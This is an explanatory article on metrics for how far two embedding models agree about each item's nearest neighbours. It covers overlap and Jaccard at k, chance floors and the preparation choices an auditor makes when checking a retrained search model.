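# Metrics for nearest-neighbour agreement between two embedding spaces

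## Neighbour lists, similarity audits and retraining

Nearest-neighbour agreement measures how far two embedding models pick out the same items as most similar to a given item. An embedding model is a neural network that turns an item, such as a text or an image, into a fixed-length list of numbers called a vector. Training pushes the model to give similar items similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors can indicate how alike the model treats the items. Search engines and duplicate detectors use these distances, and auditors use them to find out which cases a system treats as similar. When a developer retrains the model, the vectors all change, and the auditor has to work out whether the earlier findings still hold. Several scores exist for this purpose, and they define agreement differently.

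### From vectors to neighbour lists

Google's documentation for its embedding models, *Embeddings*, includes an example that compares three questions, about the meaning of life, the purpose of existence and how to bake a cake. The model turns each question into a vector of 3,072 numbers by default, and a few lines of code print how similar each pair is. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a reader could look up. A vector's position relative to the others is what matters, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an embedding by the similarities it induces between data points.

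Nearness is commonly measured by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because cosine similarity ignores length, the two measures can give different nearest neighbours. For example, (3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 to (1, 0) and a Euclidean distance of 2 from it, while (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0 and a distance of about 1.4. The nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is therefore (3, 0) by cosine similarity but (0, 1) by Euclidean distance. When every vector has length one, as Google's default vectors do, both measures rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

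A case here is one item under comparison, such as a text, an image, a legal decision or a prompt. The case pool is the set of n cases among which the auditor looks for neighbours. To get a case's neighbour list at k, the auditor measures its distance to every other case in the pool, sorts those cases from nearest to farthest, and keeps the first k in order.

A neighbour list gives the names of the k nearest cases in order but omits their distances, so a case surrounded by near-duplicates and a case with nothing like it both get a list of k names.

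### What an audit reads off the lists

Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office look up precedents with a search tool built on an embedding of the office's past decisions. An auditor picks one refused claim and reads its neighbour list.

She might report that the two decisions closest to this claim are refusals from 2019 and 2021, and give their file numbers. This is a named-neighbour finding, which identifies the particular cases closest to a given case. It matters when somebody is going to open those files, or when the complaint is that the tool keeps showing caseworkers the same bad precedent.

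She might instead report that eight of the ten nearest decisions concern claimants from the same district. This is a neighbourhood-share finding, a claim about the share of a case's neighbours that have some label or property, so any eight decisions from that district would support it. Fairness audits often take this form. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) analyses audits that compare the model's prediction for each person with its predictions for that person's k nearest neighbours and average the result, on the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. Noise, missing values or a different normalisation can change the neighbours without changing any prediction, and the fairness verdict then changes too. With predictions between 0 and 1 and k at 10, replacing one neighbour can move a person's score by at most a tenth, so the effect depends on how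 many neighbours are replaced and how much the new neighbours' predictions differ from those of the neighbours they replace.

The third possibility is an ordering finding, that a given case is closer to one case than to another. For example, the auditor might report that the refused claim lies closer to a fraud case than to an ordinary late filing. In *Human Preference aligned Tabular Similarity*, Hoppe, Franz and colleagues (2026) used comparisons of this form to test ten embedding methods on workplace tickets. Three people rated the six nearest neighbours of 20 chosen tickets, and the team turned the ratings into triplets of the form "x is more similar to this ticket than y is". The methods matched the rater's order on between 78.8% and 93.4% of the triplets.

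In the same pilot, the three raters gave identical ratings to only 63 of the 120 pairs. Hoppe and colleagues think much of this disagreement is legitimate, since an engineer may call two parts similar because of their shape and a purchaser because they come from the same supplier. A finding based on neighbour lists can establish which cases the model places together, but whether they should be together is a separate question. The finding may no longer hold after retraining, even if nobody was wrong about similarity.

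### What retraining can change

The smallest change in retraining is a new random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. For some methods, this changes the nearest neighbours even when the data and the recipe stay the same. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec, an early method that gives each word one vector, on New York Times arts coverage from three random starts and listed the ten nearest neighbours of "international" each time. "Metropolitan" ranked first, second and third in the three lists. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three, while "chairwoman" appeared in one and "jazz" in another. On average, two lists shared four of their ten words.

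That result comes from an old method on a small collection, so the figure of four in ten can't be assumed to hold for a current text model. But a more recent study also found the effect. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained five methods that embed the nodes of a network, with 30 runs for nearly every setting on seven real datasets. The neighbour lists of different runs hardly ever came close to maximum agreement, while accuracy on the prediction tasks barely varied from run to run.

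A stable benchmark score is poor evidence that a model's neighbour lists are stable across retraining. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), for example, reports three additional training runs of a text embedding model for African languages, each with a different seed, whose benchmark averages all fell between 63.5 and 63.6. Those averages don't show how well the neighbour lists from the three runs agree.

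Some neighbour relations persist across random seeds. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows ten trainings of one image classifier, with a representation limited to two dimensions so that it can be plotted. The classes "cat" and "dog" are neighbours in all ten, as are "automobile" and "truck". "Airplane" and "bird" are neighbours in only five, and in four of the others "frog" is between them. An auditor with only one of these models could not tell which neighbour relations were stable across seeds.

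A developer may also swap in a later checkpoint, a copy of the same network saved further along in the same training run. The effect on the neighbours must depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) gives figures for the most extreme case, an untrained network compared with a finished one. Among image models, two untrained networks of the same design shared on average 83% of their neighbours, while an untrained network and a trained one shared 19%. Two checkpoints from the last stretch of training should share far more than 19%, though these figures don't show how much more.

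New data is a different sort of change, because the world the data describes has changed. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) compared word embeddings trained on the 2017 and 2018 versions of Wikipedia. The experiments first matched the random seeds of the classifiers built on the embeddings, to exclude that source of difference, and a further check let those seeds vary as well. Outside experiments, a model retrained on this year's data normally has a new seed too, so the change in its neighbour lists combines the effects of both.

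The largest change is a new model version, which may combine a new architecture, size and training recipe. In *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give version upgrades, changes of size and adaptation to new tasks as the common reasons for replacing an embedding model. They studied search indexes that link nearby vectors. They built indexes for a million text passages with four older models, then replaced the old vectors with those of one new model, kept the links, and searched. With the links from one older model, the search still found 99.4% of the true ten nearest neighbours. With the links from another it found 75.5%, compared with 99.8% for an index built afresh. The gap suggests that some model changes disturb neighbourhoods much more than others, though these percentages aren't neighbour-agreement scores, because a search can find its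 way around a bad link.

### Why the vectors themselves cannot be compared

Measuring the distance between a case's old and new vectors does not show whether a retrained model treats the case differently, because the vector can move even when the treatment stays the same.

Training usually doesn't tie directions in an embedding space to fixed meanings, so two training runs can produce the same arrangement of cases, but rotated. Suppose two cases are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Rotating the space by 90 degrees moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity and distance between them are unchanged, but the first case's old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, even though they represent the same case. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that rotations and reflections preserve all distances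 and angles between cases, so one may treat two such representations as equivalent even though every coordinate differs.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) showed with real models that coordinates change with each training run but angles stay roughly the same. When they trained one small image network several times, the points rotated together between runs and kept nearly the same distances from each other. They also compared each word's vectors in two public word embeddings and found an average cosine similarity of 0.01. When they instead described each word by its similarities to 300 reference words in its own space, the average rose to 0.86. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) builds on the same observation.

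Vectors also can't be subtracted from each other if their dimensions differ, as when the old model gives 768 numbers and the new one 3,072. Matching dimensions don't guarantee that two spaces are compatible. Google's two current embedding models both give 3,072 numbers by default, but Google's documentation describes their spaces as incompatible and instructs users to embed all their data again. A developer can, however, deliberately keep a new model compatible with the old one. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a system that passes each new embedding through a linear map so that programs built for the previous version can still use it.

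Neighbour lists avoid these problems because they contain names, and case a is the same legal decision in both spaces, whatever its coordinates. Each list depends only on distances within one space, so rotating that space or scaling it by a constant factor doesn't change the list. The two spaces can also have different numbers of dimensions.

Retraining does more than rotate the space, which would leave the neighbour lists unchanged. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotation between the spaces of two released text models and used it to send the new model's queries to the old model's index. This recovered 46.8% of the new model's search quality, while the old model with its own queries reached about 95%. Neighbour lists can also change when a space keeps its overall shape. In experiments by Schumacher and colleagues, embeddings from the node2vec method often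 agreed almost perfectly after rotation, but their neighbour lists did not. This is probably because a case's fifth and fifteenth neighbours may be almost equally far away, so an error too small to affect the overall shape can swap them.

### What should count as agreement

In an invented example with k set to 5, an item's neighbour list is a, b, c, d, e before retraining and b, a, c, f, g afterwards.

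Whether retraining has changed the finding for this case depends on what the auditor reported. If she reported that d is among the five closest neighbours, the finding no longer holds. If she reported that a is closer than b, the order has reversed, though a is still closer than c. She might instead have reported that three of the five neighbours (a, b and c) were refusals. If f and g, which replaced d and e, are both grants as d and e were, the share is still three in five. If both are refusals, the share has risen to five in five, although the neighbour lists are the same in either case.

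Overlap at k and Jaccard at k both count the names that appear on both lists, ignoring order. Here a, b and c stayed, and f and g replaced d and e. The two metrics differ only in what they divide the count by. Overlap at k is also called mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment, and Huh and colleagues used it to compare image and language models.

Neither of those scores changes when a and b swap places. Rank-biased overlap does change, because it compares the lists from the top down and gives the early places more weight. A swap at the top lowers the score more than a swap further down, which suits an audit whose readers look mainly at the first one or two precedents.

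Neither approach uses ranks outside the two lists, so neither shows where f and g ranked before retraining, which an auditor would probably want to know. They may have been sixth and seventh and narrowly overtaken d and e, or they may have been 600th and 900th, in which case the model now places two decisions next to this claim that it previously placed far from it. Trustworthiness separates these possibilities by penalising each newcomer according to how far down the old ranking it was. Continuity does the same for d and e, according to how far down the new ranking they fell.

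## Preparing two sets of neighbour lists that can be compared

All of these scores take neighbour lists as input, and the auditor makes several choices in producing those lists. Each choice can raise or lower the score even if retraining did not change how the model treats the cases.

### The same cases, read the same way

The pool has to contain the same cases in both spaces. A benefits office issues new decisions all the time, so it can easily end up comparing last year's lists with new lists from a larger archive. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a growing archive with the embedding model unchanged. The study recorded the top 50 results for 100 queries in an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more, and ran the queries again. About 80% of the original results stayed in the top 50, and they kept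 their order. The new documents made up a fifth of the larger pool, so if they were typical of the collection, they should take about a fifth of the places. An auditor who saw an overlap of 0.80 after retraining could easily attribute to the model a change caused by the larger archive.

She should therefore keep only the cases that exist in both archives and recompute both sets of neighbour lists from those cases. Deleting the new cases from finished lists would leave some lists with fewer than k neighbours.

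Both models should also process the same text. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compared ten embedding models on 500,000 scientific papers. In a test on 52,000 of them, switching models replaced on average 68.8% of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours. Keeping the model but giving it only the title, without the abstract, replaced 70.7%. Length limits can change the text without anyone noticing. One of the ten models, MiniLM, processes at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default, and it cut off the end of almost half the papers. If a retrained model accepts longer texts than its predecessor, some neighbours will change because the new model has processed the last pages of each decision. The auditor can check for this by giving both models a passage short enough for both to process in full.

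### Audited cases, the pool and the case itself

The auditor scores neighbour lists only for the audited cases, which need not be the whole pool. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 audited pairs of images and captions while searching pools of up to 15 million. An auditor can score a sample of a few thousand decisions, but the pool should be everything the search tool can return. If she leaves cases out of the pool, more distant ones move up into the lists, which then differ from those that caseworkers see.

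The choice of pool can change the score a lot. In Treny Ortega's study, two models shared 30.3% of their 25 neighbours when the search covered one discipline and one five-year period, but only 17.5% when it covered 400,000 papers from all disciplines and years. The second pool was larger and more varied, so these two figures don't show how much of the difference is due to size and how much to variety.

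A case is at distance zero from itself, so a search for a case that is in the pool normally returns that case first. Huh et al. and Koepke et al. both leave it out. If it is left in, it takes one place in each list and always counts as a match. At k = 1, any two models would then agree perfectly. At k = 10, if the models agree on 30% of the other nine places, the score is 0.37 instead of about 0.30. The auditor should remove the case by its file number, because deleting the first result may remove an exact copy and leave the case itself in the list.

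### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates can push the score in either direction. If a decision has one copy in the archive, both models will probably put that copy first, which gives an easy match. Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches between image and text models that remained in their largest pools were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

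A large group of near-duplicates can instead lower the overlap. Suppose an archive holds 40 letters written from one template, and k is 10. Each letter has 39 near-duplicates, and tiny differences determine which ten are in its neighbour list. If each model's ten are effectively random, the two lists share about 2.6 letters on average, an overlap of 0.26, even though both models place all 40 letters together.

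How much removing duplicates matters depends on the collection. Treny Ortega removed duplicates and doubtful records, which left 448,886 of the 500,000 papers, and average overlap rose only from 30.58% to 31.43%. Most of that rise came from the smaller pool; with pool size fixed, the gain was at most 0.28 percentage points. Koepke and colleagues had a much more repetitive source, and their filter cut 3.58 million captioned Wikipedia images to 2.39 million.

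The auditor also has to state what she counts as a duplicate. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares two rules on 13,197 prompts from real chatbot users. Exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, while MinHash, which finds texts sharing most of their three-word sequences, flagged 31.32%. Whichever rule she picks, she should apply it to the texts and not to the vectors. If she looked for duplicates in the old embedding space, the choice of test cases for the new model would depend on the old one.

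*Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), a report on a shared test of search systems, describes several ways to handle the duplicates: leaving them in, reducing each cluster to a single item before searching, or searching everything and merging the copies in the results. Merging afterwards can leave a list with too few neighbours, so for an audit it is better to reduce the clusters first. For a named-neighbour finding, the auditor should also record which files each remaining case represents, because a caseworker who opens another copy is still reading the same precedent.

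### Distance, centring and normalisation

The auditor should use the same distance measure as the search tool. Some tools rank by dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. The dot product grows with vector length, so an unusually long vector can get into many lists and become a hub. Cosine similarity ignores length, so cosine lists for a tool that ranks by dot product could differ a lot from the ones its users see.

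Research protocols often include steps that a working tool lacks. Huh and colleagues cap values above the 95th percentile because language models tend to produce a few extreme values that can dominate a distance. They also compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, whereas an audit should choose the layer in advance.

Centring, another such step, subtracts the average of all the vectors in a space from each one. It is usually followed by normalisation, which scales every vector back to length one. Subtracting the same vector from every case leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it changes cosine similarities because angles depend on where the origin is. In an invented example, a case at (5, 1) has two possible neighbours, at (10, 2) and (5, 2). The first points in the same direction as the case, so it is nearer by cosine similarity. If the average of the pool is (4, 0),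 centring moves the case to (1, 1) and the other two to (6, 2) and (1, 2). Their cosine similarities to the case are then 0.89 and 0.95, so the second becomes the nearest neighbour.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested centring on 30 sets of vectors from language, text embedding, image and image–text models. They measured overlap at 10 for every pair of sets, using random samples of 1,000 items from a collection of captioned photographs. They found that centring and normalising raised agreement for every pair, by up to about 0.06. They think each model has its own bias, partly a shift common to all its vectors, and that subtracting the average removes some of this bias. Each pair compared two different models, mostly from different developers. Two versions of one model may have a similar shift, so centring would probably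 raise their agreement by less.

An auditor could report better agreement after retraining just by adding a centring step. If the tool doesn't centre its vectors, the main score should come from uncentred vectors, with the centred score beside it. The centred score should subtract from each space's vectors that space's own average, computed over the common pool.

### Rare cases

Bangachev and colleagues also asked whether models agree less about things that are rare in their training data. Usually only a model's developer knows how often it has seen a given item, so they used single English words, whose frequency is easy to estimate. They sorted the words from common to rare and measured how much language models and text embedding models agreed on neighbours within windows of 500 words. Overlap at 10 ranged from roughly 0.35 for some pairs of models on common words to about 0.10 for other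 pairs on rare words.

Agreement was close to a − b/√f, where f is the word's frequency and a and b are constants for each pair of models. A word four times rarer than another therefore falls twice as far below a. The error of a statistical estimate shrinks in the same way as the number of observations grows, and Bangachev and colleagues suggest that a model's vector for a word is a kind of estimate. The trend persisted when they kept only words that every model reads as one token, and when they kept only one part of speech. It could still arise because a window of rare words contains fewer natural neighbours for each word. It also may not hold for texts as long as legal decisions, or for the largest current models, which have far more parameters than the models tested (at most 4 billion).

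Even so, the result is a good reason to report rare cases separately. In an invented example, 95% of the audited decisions are of common types with an overlap of 0.80, and the other 5% are of rare types with an overlap of 0.40. The average overlap is 0.78, which looks fine, but decisions about claimants with unusual circumstances have lost most of their old neighbours.

The auditor should choose the rare groups before she sees any scores, using something she can count, such as claim type or language. If a group has too few cases in her sample, she can audit more of them without changing the pool. Treny Ortega similarly added 100,000 papers to enlarge small groups but left those papers out of the search across the general collection.

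### Ties and approximate search

Identical texts normally get identical vectors, so several cases can tie for the last place on a neighbour list. After removing duplicate images, Koepke and colleagues still had 2,716 items with the caption "coat of arms". Software often breaks such ties by storage order. This inflates the overlap if both spaces store the cases in the same order, because both lists then include the same cases from the tied group, and lowers it if the orders differ.

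Removing duplicates gets rid of most ties. The auditor can break the rest by file number, so that anyone can reproduce the lists. The auditor can then score the lists again with the file numbers reversed in one space. The difference between the two scores shows how much the ties affect the result. Rank-biased overlap needs a separate formula for tied ranks.

Approximate search saves time by checking only part of the pool, so it can miss true neighbours. If two indexes each find 95% of them and miss different ones, even identical spaces will have an overlap of only about 0.90. Exact search avoids this and is practical when the audited sample is small. Koepke and colleagues used it on pools of up to 15 million. If caseworkers use an approximate index, the auditor can also score its lists and compare the results with those from exact search to see how much of the disagreement comes from the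 index.

### Variation without retraining

An unchanged model can give slightly different vectors for the same text. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a different total. *DiFR* (2025) explains that for large language models the order often depends on how many requests a server is processing together, and that the graphics processor (GPU) and software version matter too.

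Wang and colleagues looked for this variation with ReproRAG, their framework for testing systems that search documents by embedding. They ran three embedding models five times under each of eight combinations of number format and software settings, and the five runs within each combination gave identical vectors. Switching from 32-bit numbers to a common 16-bit format moved the vectors by about 0.0006, and switching to BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, moved them by about 0.006. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many neighbours changed as a result. If no vector moves by more than 0.0063, two neighbours can swap places only if their Euclidean distances to the case differ by less than about 0.025, but in a dense pool many neighbours may have distances that close.

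The search index was also stable. With fixed random seeds, each index, exact or approximate, returned the same lists in all five runs, and moving the search to a GPU made no difference. Approximate search can still be inaccurate, because it can miss the same true neighbours in every run.

A later study found that hardware can affect results. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system that finds passages in regulatory documents and has a language model assess them. With default settings, the embeddings varied. Once the software prevented the grouping of requests from affecting the results, embeddings and search results were byte-identical across machines with the same GPU model. The system's outputs changed when it ran on a different GPU model. The system retrieves six passages per item. If a change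 of GPU replaced one of the six for every sixth item (an invented figure), the average overlap would be about 0.97 with no retraining. Wang and colleagues may have seen no variation between runs because they repeated each run under the same conditions.

### The null run

An auditor can check for all of this with a null run. She embeds the common pool twice with the same unchanged model, shuffling the texts the second time so that the server groups them differently. She then builds two sets of neighbour lists and scores them exactly as she will score the real comparison.

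Two runs on the same machine with the same settings must score exactly 1 on overlap at k, Jaccard at k, trustworthiness and continuity. Rank-biased overlap must reach the highest value its formula allows for lists of that length. A score near zero probably means that the file numbers and vectors no longer match. A score slightly below 1 suggests rounding, ties or an approximate index, and the analyst should find the cause before going on.

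Often the real comparison can't keep everything the same, for example because the office stored its old vectors a year ago on other hardware. The auditor should then do a second null run that includes those differences. This means embedding the pool again with the old model on the current machine and comparing the result with the stored vectors. The overlap may be below 1. If it is 0.97, an overlap of 0.97 after retraining is no evidence that the new model changed anything.

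A null run can't catch a mistake that affects both sets of lists equally. For example, if the auditor forgets to leave each case out of its own neighbour list, the null run still gives an agreement of 1. A null run also doesn't show how much a new random seed would change the neighbours, because it involves no training.

### Settings to freeze and publish

The auditor should fix these settings before she scores the retrained model, and publish them with the result:

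- the file numbers of the audited cases and of the common pool, with the size of each
- the text given to each model, its length limit, and the rule for turning it into one vector
- the removal of each case from its own list, by file number
- the duplicate rule and the number of cases it removed
- the distance, and any capping, centring or normalisation
- k and the tie-breaking rule
- the type of search index, with its settings and random seed
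- the model version, number format, GPU model and software versions
- the rare groups that get their own line, with the number of audited cases in each
- the score of every null run

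## Counting shared neighbours: overlap and Jaccard at k

Once the auditor has fixed her settings, she has two lists of k neighbours for each audited case, one from each embedding space. The simplest comparison is to count the cases that appear on both lists. Overlap at k and Jaccard at k are both calculated from this count, m, and range from 0 (no cases in common) to 1 (the same k cases on each list).

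### Two ways to divide the count

Overlap divides m by k, the length of each list. Jaccard divides m by the number of distinct cases across the two lists. The lists have 2k places in total, and each shared case takes up two, so the number of distinct cases is 2k − m.

In the earlier invented example, the list a, b, c, d, e became b, a, c, f, g, so k is 5 and m is 3. Overlap is 3/5, or 0.60. The two lists contain seven distinct cases, a to g, so Jaccard is 3/7, or 0.43. Jaccard is lower because its denominator includes both the cases that left the list and the cases that replaced them.

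Dividing the top and bottom of m/(2k − m) by k gives a conversion that works for any k. If o is the overlap for one case, its Jaccard score is o/(2 − o). In the other direction, a Jaccard score of j corresponds to an overlap of 2j/(1 + j). For a single case, then, the two scores carry the same information. With k at 10 they compare as follows:

| Shared cases | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
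| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agreement value is easy to misread if the score isn't named. For example, if an office required "neighbour agreement of at least 0.5" after retraining, a case with six shared neighbours out of ten would pass on overlap (0.6) but fail on Jaccard (6/14, or about 0.43).

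### Why the averages can disagree

An audit usually reports the mean of the scores for many cases, and Klabunde and colleagues define the Jaccard version this way. The formula o/(2 − o) converts overlap to Jaccard for a single case, but it no longer works for averages because it is convex, meaning it gets steeper as o rises. An extra 0.01 of overlap adds about 0.005 to Jaccard when o is near 0 and about 0.02 when o is near 1.

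If every case keeps half its neighbours, mean overlap is 0.50 and mean Jaccard is 0.33. If half the cases keep all their neighbours and the other half keep none, mean overlap is still 0.50, but mean Jaccard rises to 0.50.

Mean overlap and mean Jaccard can rank two retrainings in opposite orders. In an invented example, model A keeps six of the ten old neighbours for every case, while model B keeps all ten for half the cases and none for the rest. Model A has the higher mean overlap (0.60 against 0.50), and model B has the higher mean Jaccard (0.50 against 0.43). I don't think either ranking is the correct one. With model A, every search by a caseworker returns a somewhat different set of precedents, and with model B, half the searches return nothing that they returned before. The auditor should therefore publish the number of cases at each value of m along with the average. Klabunde and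 colleagues also point out that the distribution of per-case scores can be informative.

If a study publishes only mean overlap, ō, a reader can work out a range for mean Jaccard. The minimum is ō/(2 − ō), which occurs when all cases have the same overlap, and the maximum is ō, which occurs when every case has an overlap of 0 or 1. For example, a mean overlap of 0.40 puts mean Jaccard between 0.25 and 0.40.

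Mean overlap is easier to interpret than mean Jaccard. A value of 0.80 means that, on average, 80% of a case's old neighbours are still among its new ones. Mean overlap also limits how much the share of neighbours with a given label can have changed. If k − m of a case's neighbours change, that share can change by at most (k − m)/k, which is 1 − o. With a mean overlap of 0.80, the average change is therefore at most 0.20. Mean Jaccard gives a looser limit.

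### The chance floor

Two spaces that have nothing to do with each other will still share a few neighbours. The old list picks out k of the n − 1 other cases in the pool. If the new list were a random draw of k cases from the same n − 1, the number shared would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

P(m) = C(k, m) × C(n − 1 − k, k − m) / C(n − 1, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the possible new lists that contain exactly m of the old neighbours, and the denominator counts all possible new lists.

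By chance, each of the k places on the new list goes to an old neighbour with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected number of shared neighbours is k²/(n − 1). Dividing by k gives the expected overlap, k/(n − 1), which is the chance floor. For k = 10 and n = 1,001, the floor is 0.01. About 90% of cases would have no shared neighbours, 9% would have one, and 0.4% would have more than one.

Some cases appear on far more neighbour lists than others, so real lists aren't random draws. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) proves briefly that the floor still holds. The proof keeps both sets of lists fixed and shuffles which case in one space corresponds to which case in the other. Each neighbour is then equally likely to be matched with any of the n − 1 other cases, so the average overlap across all possible shuffles is exactly k/(n − 1). Two models can still score above this merely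 because the same cases are popular neighbours in both, so hubs need a separate check.

Jaccard has a lower chance floor than overlap. When the number of shared neighbours, m, is small compared with k, the denominator 2k − m is close to 2k, so the Jaccard score is about half the overlap. For k = 10 and a pool of 1,001, the exact Jaccard floor is 0.0053, slightly more than half the overlap floor of 0.01 because Jaccard is a convex function of m. The approximation fails when k is a large fraction of the pool size, n. At k = n − 1, each list contains all the other cases, and both floors are 1.

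The n in the formula is the size of the pool, even if the auditor scores only a few of its cases. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of the same astronomical objects as seen by two sky surveys. They searched for the ten nearest neighbours among 3,277 objects, which gives a floor of about 0.0031. The mean overlap was 0.022, which is low but about seven times what chance would give. *CHORD* (2026), which compares language models on 5,000 examples, has a floor of about 0.002. Floors this low hardly matter when a retrained model scores 0.80. The floor matters much more in a small pool. If the auditor searched only among 41 decisions of a rare type with k at 10, unrelated models would score 0.25. A larger pool can lower the measured score as well as the floor, as Koepke and colleagues found with k held fixed.

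The formulas for overlap and Jaccard don't include the number of dimensions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) contrasts this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that compares the similarities between all pairs of cases. The usual form of CKA gives unrelated spaces a higher score as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of cases, so a wider model can appear to agree better with every other model. Overlap and Jaccard avoid this problem when an auditor compares a 768-dimensional embedding with a 3,072-dimensional replacement.

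The chance floor of k/(n − 1) is right only for a comparison chosen in advance. If a researcher tries several layers of each model and reports the best match, that floor is too low. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest of many chance scores lies above the average chance score, and that the excess grows with the number of layer pairs searched. Even for a comparison chosen in advance, the floor is only an average, and a permutation test can show how far chance scores spread around it.

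### What "mutual" means

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour metric of Huh and colleagues is overlap at k. They set k to 10 and used 1,000 photographs to compare image models with each other and 1,024 captioned images to compare image models with language models.

"Mutual" here means that a neighbour is on the item's list in both spaces. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) state this definition in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, which compares how robot models represent camera images and instructions with how the robot's arm moved. They also note that the relation is not symmetric. For example, a refused claim with unusual facts may have a routine 2019 decision on its list in both spaces, while the claim is on the decision's list in neither, because the decision has hundreds of closer neighbours. Overlap still counts the decision as a shared neighbour of the claim. This is right for an audit, because a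 caseworker who looks up the claim will see the decision in either version of the tool.

Elsewhere, "mutual nearest neighbours" means two points that are each on the other's list. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the term this way and presents the metric of Huh and colleagues as a variant, although that metric doesn't require the relation to go both ways. The paper's definition also requires searching for each point's neighbours in the other set of vectors, which an auditor can't do with an old and a retrained model because their vectors aren't directly comparable.

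Cycle k-NN does test for a return link. A case passes if at least one of its neighbours in one space has that case on its own list in the other space, and the score is the share of cases that pass. Gröger and colleagues call it stricter than overlap. I doubt this is true in general, since a case needs only one return link and has k chances of getting one. With random lists, k at 10 and a pool of 1,001, just under 10% of cases would pass by chance, while the expected overlap would be 1%.

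The formula for mutual k-NN in Huh et al. divides the number of shared neighbours by k, which gives overlap, but a table in the same paper describes the metric as "intersection over union", which is Jaccard. When the formula gives 0.60, a programmer who followed the table would report 0.43. Gröger et al. and Hoy et al. both divide by k, so overlap is the safer reading of "mutual k-NN" in recent work.

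*To Align or Not To Align* uses a formula that looks different from ordinary overlap but is equivalent to it. The formula divides the total number of shared neighbours across all n cases by the square root of the product of two totals, each found by comparing one space with itself. A space shares all k neighbours with itself in every case, so both totals are n × k, and so is the denominator. Xie and colleagues define overlap, but the score they report weights the shared neighbours by similarity and isn't guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1.

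Jaccard at k has aliases too. Klabunde and colleagues list "nearest neighbor graph similarity" and "nearest neighbor topological similarity".

### p@n and j@n in word-embedding research

Both scores were in use well before 2024 in research on whether word embeddings stay the same when retrained. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, calls overlap p@n and Jaccard j@n, where n is the length of the list (k here), not the size of the pool.

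In *Bad Company*, Hellrich and Hahn (2016) studied modern and historical English and German. They found word neighbourhoods so unreliable that they doubted whether these could support qualitative conclusions about meaning, such as how a word's sense had changed over time. A named-neighbour finding is a similar conclusion, though it concerns newer models and whole documents.

Rettenmeier lists the 2016 paper under Jaccard, but Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2018), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, list it under percentage overlap. They are probably right, since two of them wrote the 2016 paper.

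Wendlandt and colleagues used the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two embedding spaces share, and *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) adopted the same definition. Both average over pairs when there are more than two spaces. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) gives the formula as shared neighbours divided by k, averaged over the vocabulary. This quantity became known as mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment three years later.

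Hellrich and colleagues used j@n but extended it to many models at once. They divided the number of words on every model's list by the number on at least one list. This is stricter than averaging the Jaccard scores of all pairs. Suppose three lists of ten words have six words in common, and each pair shares two more that the third list lacks. Any two lists share eight of their twelve distinct words, a Jaccard score of 0.67. All three share six of twelve, a score of 0.50.

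Each of their published figures combines nine models at a time, so the average for pairs of models must be at least as high. When they retrained word2vec on the same Wikipedia text, j@10 was 0.488 for the 1,000 most frequent words. A matrix factorisation method with no random step scored 1.000, but its neighbours still depended on the training data. Its score fell to 0.651 when each model was trained on a different random sample of about two-thirds of the articles.

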